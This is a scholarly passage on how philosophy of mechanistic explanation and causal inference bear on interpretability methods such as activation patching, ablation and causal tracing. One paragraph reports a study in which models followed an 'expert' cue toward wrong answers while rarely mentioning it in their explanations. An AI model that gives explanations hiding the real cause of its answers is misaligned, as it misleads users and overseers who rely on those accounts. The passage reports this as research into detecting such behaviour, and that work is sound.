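The new mechanists, philosophers who study explanation mainly in biology, begin with a system's parts, whereas someone who matches a network to an algorithm begins with the algorithm and looks for parts that carry it out. The new mechanists hold that a mechanism claim should state what the parts are, what each one does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. A list of components that make a difference to the output provides only some of this information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the earliest clear statement of the view was Bechtel and Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity* (1993).

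### Entities, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of its examples, a neuron signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing and binding are activities. Organisation includes where the entities are and the order and speed of the activities. For instance, the two neurons have to be close enough for the molecules to drift across.

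A complete description also has no gaps. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and Machamer and colleagues count an arrow that nobody can explain as a gap. Patching can show that A affects B without identifying the activity. Wang and colleagues explained one such arrow in the IOI circuit when they found that the S-Inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

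The order of the parts matters too, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. The same 26 heads in the opposite order could not do the task, since the name movers would act before any head had detected the repeated name.

### Craver's test for components

Not every part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. A car's engine and petrol tank help to explain why it accelerates, but its mud flaps do not, as *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* puts it in summarising Carl Craver's account. Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a test called mutual manipulability. Let ψ be what a whole system S does, and φ what a part X does. Then φ is relevant to ψ if

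1. X is a part of S,
2. some intervention on φ changes ψ, and
3. some intervention on ψ changes φ.

If neither kind of intervention works, φ is irrelevant. If only one works, the question stays open.

Craver called this relation constitutive relevance and meant it to be distinct from causation. A causal history of a language model's ability would describe how the model was trained, whereas a constitutive explanation would describe the components that exercise the ability now.

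*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Biologists can use three experiments to check whether a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, and each has a counterpart in an artificial neural network.

| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
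|---|---|---|
| Interference | Silence the neuron, tap the head, and see whether the worm still reverses | Ablate or noise a head on the clean prompt, and see whether the answer survives |
| Stimulation | Drive the neuron with a current, and see whether the worm reverses | Denoise a head, or inject activity into it, on a prompt where the behaviour is absent, and see whether the answer appears |
| Top-down activation | Tap the head, and record the neuron while the worm reverses | Switch to a prompt that calls for the behaviour, and record both the head and the output |

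Automated circuit searches often omit stimulation, since they mostly rely on noising. Top-down activation is usually only partly carried out. Every patching experiment saves a component's activity on one prompt, but the restored fraction describes only the output. In a full top-down experiment, a researcher would record the component's activity over many prompts, some that require the behaviour and some that don't, and check whether it varies with the task. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they measured how strongly the name movers attend to the indirect object.

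### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The third condition requires an intervention on a whole that changes one of its parts. Woodward's definition forbids an intervention from reaching the effect by a route that bypasses the cause, and Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that no intervention on a whole can obey this rule. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, sets out their reasoning. Suppose that a researcher does something and both ψ and φ change. There are three possible explanations:

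- The change in ψ caused the change in φ. But a whole cannot cause its own part, because causes and effects must be separate.
- The change in φ caused the change in ψ. This fails for the same reason.
- The researcher's action changed both. But then it reached φ by a route that bypasses ψ, so it was not a proper intervention on ψ.

In a network, ψ might be GPT-2 small's entire computation of the answer "Mary", from prompt to logits. Changing the prompt changes that computation only by changing the token vectors and then the heads' activity. Nobody can change the computation first and change the heads' activity as a result.

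Woodward later relaxed the definition to allow variables that depend on each other non-causally, as wholes and parts do. Krickel explains that this makes interventions on wholes possible, but a whole and its parts then meet the definition of cause and effect, which Craver wanted to avoid. Krickel proposes looking for causal relations between a component and particular stages of the phenomenon, instead of the phenomenon as a whole.

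### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues also divide the phenomenon into stages. They describe it as a process that runs from an input to an output, and they no longer suppose that anyone intervenes on the whole. Tapping the worm's head is an intervention on the input, and the worm's reversal is the output. Four conditions together are enough to establish that a component belongs to the mechanism:

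- Interference: when the input is present, inhibiting the component alters or prevents the output.
- Stimulation: stimulating the component produces the output.
- Activation: when the input leads to the output, the component is active too.
- Matching: the activity that researchers produce or suppress is of the same kind as the activity that the input produces, and in an overlapping range.

The matching condition prevents the mistaken conclusion that brushing a worm's head can kill its ALML neuron. Brushing makes the neuron fire faster, and driving it hard enough can kill it, but brushing never makes it fire that fast.

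Craver and colleagues call these conditions "matched interlevel experiments". They argue that the conditions work because constitutive relevance is causal betweenness. A component is relevant if the input helps produce its activity and its activity helps produce the output.

Activation patching fits the conditions closely. In denoising, matching holds automatically because the inserted vector is exactly what the component produces on the clean prompt. A head that passes in both directions therefore counts as a component of the mechanism, at least for the pair of prompts used.

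The final residual stream also passes the test, since it lies between the prompt and the logits. A mechanist can accept this, because the claim is only that the stream is one stage of the process. The mechanism is the whole series of stages, including whatever produced the stream's contents. On this view, a restored output can justify calling a head a component, but is never enough by itself to show that the head is the whole mechanism.

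The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Craver and colleagues describe two sorts of component that the conditions miss. One is a redundant component, such as a kidney. A person can usually lose one without any change in the concentration of the blood plasma, because the other compensates. Similarly, interfering with one input of an OR gate doesn't change the output if the other input is on.

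The other is a fixed support, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals. Pedalling would not move the bicycle without it, but pedalling does not change the bracket, and a rider cannot drive the bicycle by adjusting it. A head that writes the same vector on both prompts would be similar. Later layers might rely on that vector as a constant, so setting it to zero could do damage, but patching it from one run into the other would change nothing.

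### Is lying between input and output enough?

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) objects that the new account abandons the aims of the old one. If components are whatever lies on the causal path from input to output, finding them is ordinary causal discovery, and constitutive explanation is just a kind of causal explanation.

The new conditions also never exclude a component from a mechanism. In 2007 Craver argued that changes in the brain's blood flow are not part of the mechanism for a mental task, because preventing them does not stop people from performing it. Under the new conditions, that result would not exclude them, since a component can fail the interference test because it is redundant. This is a serious gap for neural networks, because researchers also want to know which components they can leave out of a circuit.

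Baumgartner and Casini add that the meaning of "between" is unclear. If it means only that a causal path runs through the component, the activation test plus either interference or stimulation would establish it, and the matching condition is unnecessary. If it means that some influence actually travels from the input through the component to the output, all four conditions can hold even when no influence takes that path. Their counterexample has two routes from input to output, one through component F and the other through component G, and a background condition determines which links work.

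| Background | Does the input affect F? | Does F affect the output? | Test that F passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Interference |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulation |
| 3 | Yes | No | Activation |

F passes each test in some background, and its values match. But the input never affects the output through F, because the link from the input to F and the link from F to the output never work in the same background.

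The same could happen in a network if researchers ran the three tests on different kinds of prompts. A head might respond to the repeated name in one sentence pattern and influence the answer only in another. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background constant and fixing the other route at the value it would have had if the input had not changed. If changing the input still changes the output, the influence must pass through F.

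In their example, denoising with a matched pair of prompts is equivalent to this test, because G keeps its corrupted value while F takes its clean one. Denoising F restores nothing in any of the three backgrounds, which is the correct result. Injecting activity from elsewhere is less reliable. If a researcher recorded F's activity in background 3 and injected it in background 2, the output would appear, and F would wrongly look like a link between input and output.

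Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling, which defines constitution by the impossibility of intervening on a whole separately from its parts. A set of parts constitutes a phenomenon if the set contains nothing superfluous and every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of those parts, however many causes researchers add. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm describe constitution on this theory as the best explanation of why nobody can separate the phenomenon from its parts.

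Both kidneys count as components, though perhaps in different minimal sets, and the bottom bracket does not. To apply the theory to the IOI circuit, one could look for a way to change how the model finds the name without changing any head in the circuit. Finding one would show that this set of heads does not constitute the computation. Repeated failure to find one would give only inductive support for the claim that it does.

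### Whether a head causes the output or is part of computing it

An attention head can be a cause of the model's output and also a part of the computation that produces it. The logits come after the head's activity and do not contain it, so the head can cause them. The forward pass, which is the whole computation from prompt to logits, contains the head's activity, so the head is a part of it and not a cause. Craver and colleagues make the same point about the electrical pulse in a neuron. The rising phase causes the fall that follows, but it does not cause the pulse, because the pulse includes it.

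We can tell causation from the part-whole relation by asking whether a researcher could set the two variables independently. A researcher can overwrite a head's output and the final residual stream in any combination, so one can be a cause of the other. But a researcher can't change a head while holding the entire forward pass fixed, because the head is part of that pass.

For most experiments the distinction between parts and causes makes no difference, because researchers would patch the same heads and get the same numbers either way. It matters when a circuit diagram contains both a whole and one of its parts, such as the output of an MLP layer and a single direction within that output. No experiment could test whether one directly affects the other, because changing the direction changes the layer's output. An arrow between them would present a part as a cause of its own whole, so the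 diagram should include only one of them.

### How the view applies to neural networks

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. That means breaking a capability down into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the parts that perform them (localization), and putting the parts back together to see whether they work (recomposition).

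Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They recorded how its neurons responded to natural images and then to artificial ones, and found that they responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. This top-down experiment ruled out the possibility that the neurons detected only a few particular curved objects. One of the team then wrote the weights for a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the trained circuit.

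Strict mechanists may doubt that a neural network is a mechanism, because they expect a complete explanation to include physical structure and a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that explanations of networks can count as "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out some structural details. The hardware would matter if, for example, a self-driving car's processor were too slow to recognise images in time, but it rarely helps explain why a model gave a particular answer.

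*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also uses the theory to explain what makes mechanistic interpretability "mechanistic", which is that the field seeks explanations in the new mechanists' sense. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that each network has one correct division into parts. Biologists can describe a neuron's firing as a single activity within a mechanism or as a mechanism made up of ion channels, and neither description is more real. The best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers defend non-mechanistic causal explanations, and that much of this disagreement depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism".

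In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which an explanation must meet four requirements.

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not a larger system with tools or a prompting strategy.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from beginning to end without unexplained gaps.
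- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

The survey by Mueller and colleagues equates the field with extracting causal graphs. The third requirement is stricter than this, because a causal graph can contain arrows that nobody has explained.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer. Ptolemy's astronomy shows why the difference matters. As Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain*, it described the paths of the planets across the night sky but did not explain them.

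This definition assumes that the network contains something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures, which is hard to reconcile with Williams and colleagues' rejection of a single correct division. They all agree, however, that the most useful explanation depends on what people want it for.

### New words or new experiments

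A sceptic can object that this adds vocabulary but no new experiments. Researchers were already ablating, patching and recording, and calling ablation "interference" will not help them find an attention head they had missed. Baumgartner and Casini's criticism supports this objection, because if components are just intermediate causes, existing methods of causal discovery can find them.

The best reply is recomposition, which means writing a circuit's weights by hand. When researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient on its own, they keep its trained weights, so it can pass even if nobody knows what its components do. Researchers who write the weights by hand can include only what they have understood. If Olah and colleagues had misunderstood an important step, their handmade circuit would probably have behaved differently from the trained one. The similarity between the two circuits is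 therefore evidence about how the parts are organised, which neither ablation nor patching tests directly.

Recomposition is not conclusive evidence, because a trained network might produce the same responses in another way. Olah and colleagues reduced that risk by copying the structure they had traced in the trained network. Recomposition would also be much harder for the IOI circuit, because it would require writing weights for 26 heads and for the MLP layers they depend on. Olah's team took their inspiration from biology, so the sceptic can fairly say that researchers didn't need the philosophy to think of recomposition, even though it explains why recomposition is worth doing.

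## The view that experiments fix a class of explanations, not one

Several explanations of the same network can pass the same patching test or match the same algorithm, even though calling a component or circuit "the mechanism" implies that there is only one. Some researchers conclude that an experiment supports only an equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit its results equally well. They want anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to name the quantity measured, the interventions allowed and the rival explanations that remain.

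Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They compare choosing between explanations of a network to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the interventions available to a researcher determine which explanations the researcher can tell apart. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence distinguishes it from its rivals.

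### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level is not in general enough to answer questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from the layer |
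| Intervention | Does changing the layer's activity change how often the model refuses? | Intervening there changes refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this prompt. Would different activity have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that one run |

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, distinguishes interventions, which concern populations, from counterfactuals, which concern single cases. For example, suppose X is a treatment, Y an outcome and U a hidden fair coin, each either 0 or 1. In one system, Y = U. In another, Y = X when U is 1, and Y = 1 − X when U is 0. In both systems Y is 1 half the time, whatever value an experimenter gives X, so no comparison of averages can distinguish them. But changing X would have changed every individual's outcome in the second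 system and none in the first.

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors from what happened. If X and Y were both 1 in the second system, U must have been 1.
2. Action: set X to its new value, 0.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the same hidden factors. Y would have been 0.

The first step is usually the obstacle. For example, a doctor cannot observe everything about a patient that affected the outcome, or go back in time and withhold the drug.

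### Sufficiency without necessity

In the case study by Joshi and colleagues that bears most directly on patching, a researcher patches a set of components S, sees the behaviour change, and reports that S is "the mechanism". They write what the experiment identifies as an inequality between two averages over prompts x:

average of P(output | do(S = patched value), x) ≠ average of P(output | x)

In words, patching S shifts the model's outputs on average. This makes S a "control handle", but it leaves open whether the behaviour would survive without S and whether other components would work just as well. For S to be necessary on a particular prompt x₀, removing it must change the output:

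output on x₀ with S set to 0 ≠ output on x₀

Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level because it concerns a particular run. They argue that establishing it requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. To establish uniqueness, a researcher must also rule out other pathways within a stated class of mechanisms. They recommend combining denoising with noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, as one practical step towards meeting these requirements.

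"Sufficient" has a weak meaning in this case study. The inequality holds if patching changes the average output at all, so it could be satisfied by a patch with a restored fraction of 0.05 or by a noising patch that destroys the answer. The inequality therefore shows that S is a cause, which is a weaker claim than that S is sufficient to restore the output.

### Which part of a counterfactual is hard

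Mueller argued in 2024 that counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials but easy in neural networks, where researchers control the whole computation. This seems right for single inputs, because once the prompt is known, a forward pass has no hidden factors left to infer. A researcher can run the model on x₀, run it again with S set to 0, and compare the outputs. The second run is the counterfactual, so the condition for necessity describes an ordinary ablation on one prompt.

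Joshi and colleagues disagree. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activity from "The Colosseum is in". They hold that patching performs only the action step and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. But the network's code and weights provide that structural model. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. For a single forward pass, the two appear to coincide whenever the researcher specifies exactly which variables to set.

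Hidden factors matter when a model writes text, because it usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ without any intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) separates this randomness from the rest of the computation. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to adding a suitable random number to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The method infers random numbers that could have produced the observed text and reuses them after the intervention. The IOI experiments avoid the problem because they measure logits without sampling.

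Whether a component is necessary can depend on what the researcher holds fixed. Suppose that ablating head A makes a backup head take over. If the backup is free to respond, the output survives and A is not necessary, but if the researcher freezes the backup at its activity in the clean run, the output disappears and A is necessary. Both results are exact. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed, but further data cannot settle what that should be, because it is a choice about what the claim means.

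Generalising over inputs is a separate problem. Ablating a head on 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 exact counterfactuals, but the claim "this head is necessary for IOI" also covers untested prompts. Statistical methods can extend the result to untested prompts of the same kind. Extending it to other kinds of text, a problem known in causal inference as transportability, requires further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that finding a sufficient circuit does not show that it is the only one, because the evidence, whatever its level, does not rule out alternatives. This is the strongest part of their case, and it does not depend on whether counterfactuals are easy to compute.

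The distinction affects how to read Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They had language models compare the level of each method with the level of the wording that reported it. In 53.5 per cent of the claims the wording was stronger than the method, usually by one level, as when a paper reported a patching result as "the circuit". The figure falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases don't count. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers might take the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. Their coding scheme also treated "necessary" as too strong for an ablation result. If an ablation already answers a counterfactual question about its own prompt, the fault in such claims is that they don't say whether the result holds for other prompts or what was held fixed.

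### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. For example, non-linear maps can fit an algorithm to networks with random weights.

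The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. The researcher specifies three things:

- a distribution μ over questions, such as "what would the output be if this head were set to zero?"
- a class ℰ of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- a measure D of the error in an answer

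The error of an explanation e is its average over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared irrelevant. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Existing measures fit this scheme. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D is 0 for a matching output and 1 otherwise.

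Ties come mainly from underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the evidence constrains the explanation too little. It mainly affects predictive methods such as probing, where many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the network's activity. Narrowing ℰ, for example to simpler probes, reduces the problem. Overdetermination is a property of the network itself and mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. Resolving it takes more questions, especially targeted interventions. Narrowing ℰ can do harm here, as the preference for smaller circuits did in the two-component network.

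The framework also distinguishes the effect of patching a given head from the claim that the mechanism resides there, which patching papers often conflate. The effect is identifiable because the network and the intervention are both fully specified, but the mechanism's location is not, because other pathways may account for the behaviour equally well.

To guard against dead salmons, the paper recommends running the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. In its experiment, probes trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activity beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

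The choice of comparison also affects what an intervention can show. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Telling three models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it, but they rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model's activity that encoded the cue. Intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, which would normally count as evidence that the explanation depends on the cue. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded that causal use was "not established", which leaves open that the model uses the cue in some other way.

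A researcher using the surrogate framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The framework only requires the researcher to report that choice, so that readers can see which rival explanations the study left out.

### An audit of undisclosed assumptions

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers report such choices. Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions they need to infer it from their data. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not switch on a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

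One coder judged ten well-known papers, on circuit discovery, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, against four criteria.

| Criterion | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | Explicit with its basis: 0; explicit without: 2; implicit: 8 |
| Assumptions stated in the main text | Dedicated section: 0; partial discussion: 6; none: 4 |
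| Test that could count against the claim | Yes: 0; partial: 3; none: 7 |
| Validation score, such as faithfulness, offered in place of assumptions | Yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 |

Both papers that kept validation scores separate from assumptions were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu recommend that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. For each assumption, they also recommend giving a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explaining how the conclusions would change if it failed.

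Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. Some of their coding also looks harsh. They coded the IOI paper as "none" for tests, although Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed. That is close to testing the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list.

In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which could hardly reveal a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). There is fairly good evidence that papers seldom set out their assumptions formally, but weaker evidence that they ignore them.

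### The case for doing without uniqueness

Pragmatists doubt that the rival explanations matter. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and several co-authors argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would advance a final goal, and judge interpretability by performance on those tasks. If adding a vector to a model's activations reliably makes it refuse dangerous requests, an engineer has what the job requires. Finding another vector that works equally well would not make the first less useful. A network with redundant pathways may also have no single true mechanism to find.

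Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed. The dead salmon paper, which shares much of the pragmatic outlook, adds that a usefulness score can mislead if nobody compares it with a suitable baseline.

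These replies show that a pragmatist has to care about some rival explanations, but not that only one may remain. Several may remain if they all make the same predictions wherever someone will rely on them. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Classifying prompts requires only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the classes, while steering requires the right group of directions and editing knowledge requires the individual elements. The pragmatist mainly has to show that an explanation still predicts and controls the model outside the conditions in which it was found.

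### Locating facts and editing them

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where language models store facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of a subject such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored clean activity at one place at a time. Restoring activity in the middle MLP layers was effective at recovering the answer. Their editing method, ROME, then changed the fact by rewriting the weights of one such layer. The edits succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

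In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the layer that tracing picked out, and that the best layer to edit was largely unrelated to that layer. They point out that a successful edit at a traced location does not show that editing there is necessary or the best option, or that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger.

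Both sides can use this result. Those who emphasise identification can argue that tracing measures the effect of restoring activity on one input, while editing measures the effect of a lasting change to the weights, so one need not predict the other. Mueller suggests that redundant causes, which tests of single components miss, may partly explain the mismatch. Pragmatists can argue that tracing failed as a guide to control, so researchers who want to edit facts should measure the success of edits directly. The result also counts against inferring from a restored answer that the fact was stored in that layer and nowhere else.

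Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. Earlier work had made Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful by altering 16 heads selected with probes. Using the same simple alteration, Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads worked far better than random ones. They then optimized the edit for each set of heads to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. With optimized edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also did as well, and none of them had high probing accuracy.

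These results show that successful control is weak evidence of where a model normally carries out a behaviour. An optimised edit can produce a behaviour by changing a component that normally has little to do with it, so the results do not establish that truthfulness is spread over all those heads. Probing identified the original heads, so the study does not directly test locations found by patching.

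*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later compared tracing scores with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing in Dream continued to work well in later layers where tracing found little. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is probably not an artifact of the tracing method.

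*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Gemma3, a model that handles images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing gave better results than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Most of the gains were under half a point, though one measure of generalisation rose from 70.90 to 75.01. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, so tracing may improve on them without finding the best place to edit.

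Two further findings suggest why tracing a particular fact may help so little. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best editing layer, whatever they are about. But the traced layer can move when only the wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording, though these are only a few prompts. It is therefore safer to report that restoring activity at the traced layer recovers the answer to a given sentence than to report that the model keeps the fact there.

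## Does the verdict depend on what the component's activity is replaced with?

Woodward defines an effect as a difference between two settings of a variable. The effect of "removing" an attention head is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies what replaces the head's activity. The replacement could be zero, the head's average activity, or its activity on another prompt. These are different experiments, and a component can matter in one but not in another.

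### The contrast behind each replacement

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the choice of replacement with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The network's activity reflects several facts about the prompt, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence gives a location. Zeroing a component may disrupt the completion if the component processes any of these facts, whereas substituting its activity from a matched prompt such as "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark.

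| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Nothing | This activity rather than none |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | The average level | This activity rather than the usual level |
| Resample (value on a random prompt from the set) | Information about the present prompt | Whatever is constant across the set | This activity rather than another prompt's |
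| Matched prompt | The detail in which the two prompts differ | Everything the two prompts share | This detail rather than that one |

### How faithfulness scores move

Wang and colleagues obtained their IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent by replacing whole heads with averages and treating each token position separately. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with other combinations of these choices and obtained scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while ignoring token positions lowered it. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically clear only when whole heads were ablated. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had all used different methods.

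Miller and colleagues also showed that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One attention head uses only the characters' positions from its input. Positions are the same for every text, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection from the input to the head looks unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, and the program fails. Other researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic searches based on resampling made mistakes when judged against that circuit. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that resampling requires, all three searches, two of them adapted to work on connections, recovered it perfectly.

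They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". A researcher can replace activity with zeros if the IOI circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, or with averages over similar sentences if it should include only the parts that determine which name. This difference in task explains much of the variation in the score, but not all of it. The score also rose when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first, and that choice doesn't correspond to any difference in the task.

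### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage: deletion, where later components lose information about the prompt, and spoofing, where they receive wrong information. If a head's activity is replaced with its activity on a sentence about Alice while the model is reading about Mary, the model may behave as if it were reading about Alice. The conflicting signals may also put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

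To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's activity with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the model's output with the component set to a and its normal output

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activity with the constant that does the least damage. A constant cannot contain information about the particular prompt. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and resampling amounts to choosing a constant at random. The average damage from random constants cannot be less than the damage from the best one, so optimal ablation never does more damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling.

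For the median attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 per cent as much as substituting the mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured by these older methods. Substituting activity from matched prompts came closest, with optimal ablation doing 88.9 per cent as much damage. But matched prompts are hard to construct for many tasks, and their activity can still carry information about the original prompt.

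Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a component's information. If the component only supplies a constant that later layers need, the best replacement is that constant, and the component appears not to matter. When researchers fit constants for a whole circuit, the fitting may also compensate for parts missing from the circuit.

### Unnatural states and bypass routes

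Overwriting a whole component satisfies Woodward's four conditions whatever the new value is. He does not require a value that the variable normally takes, so zeroing a head correctly shows what happens when the head is at zero. But a claim about how the network normally works needs more, so Craver and colleagues added their matching condition.

Zeroing often creates a state that the network never enters, and averaging can too. For example, a neuron that is always either −1 or 1 may have a mean of 0. Resampling keeps each component within its normal range but can combine activity that never occurs together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching single coordinates must eventually produce such combinations. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The states (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both lie inside it,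 but copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives (0.8, 0.8), which is outside the circle, 1.13 from the centre. Taking the replacement activity from a matched prompt carries less risk because the two prompts share most of their words.

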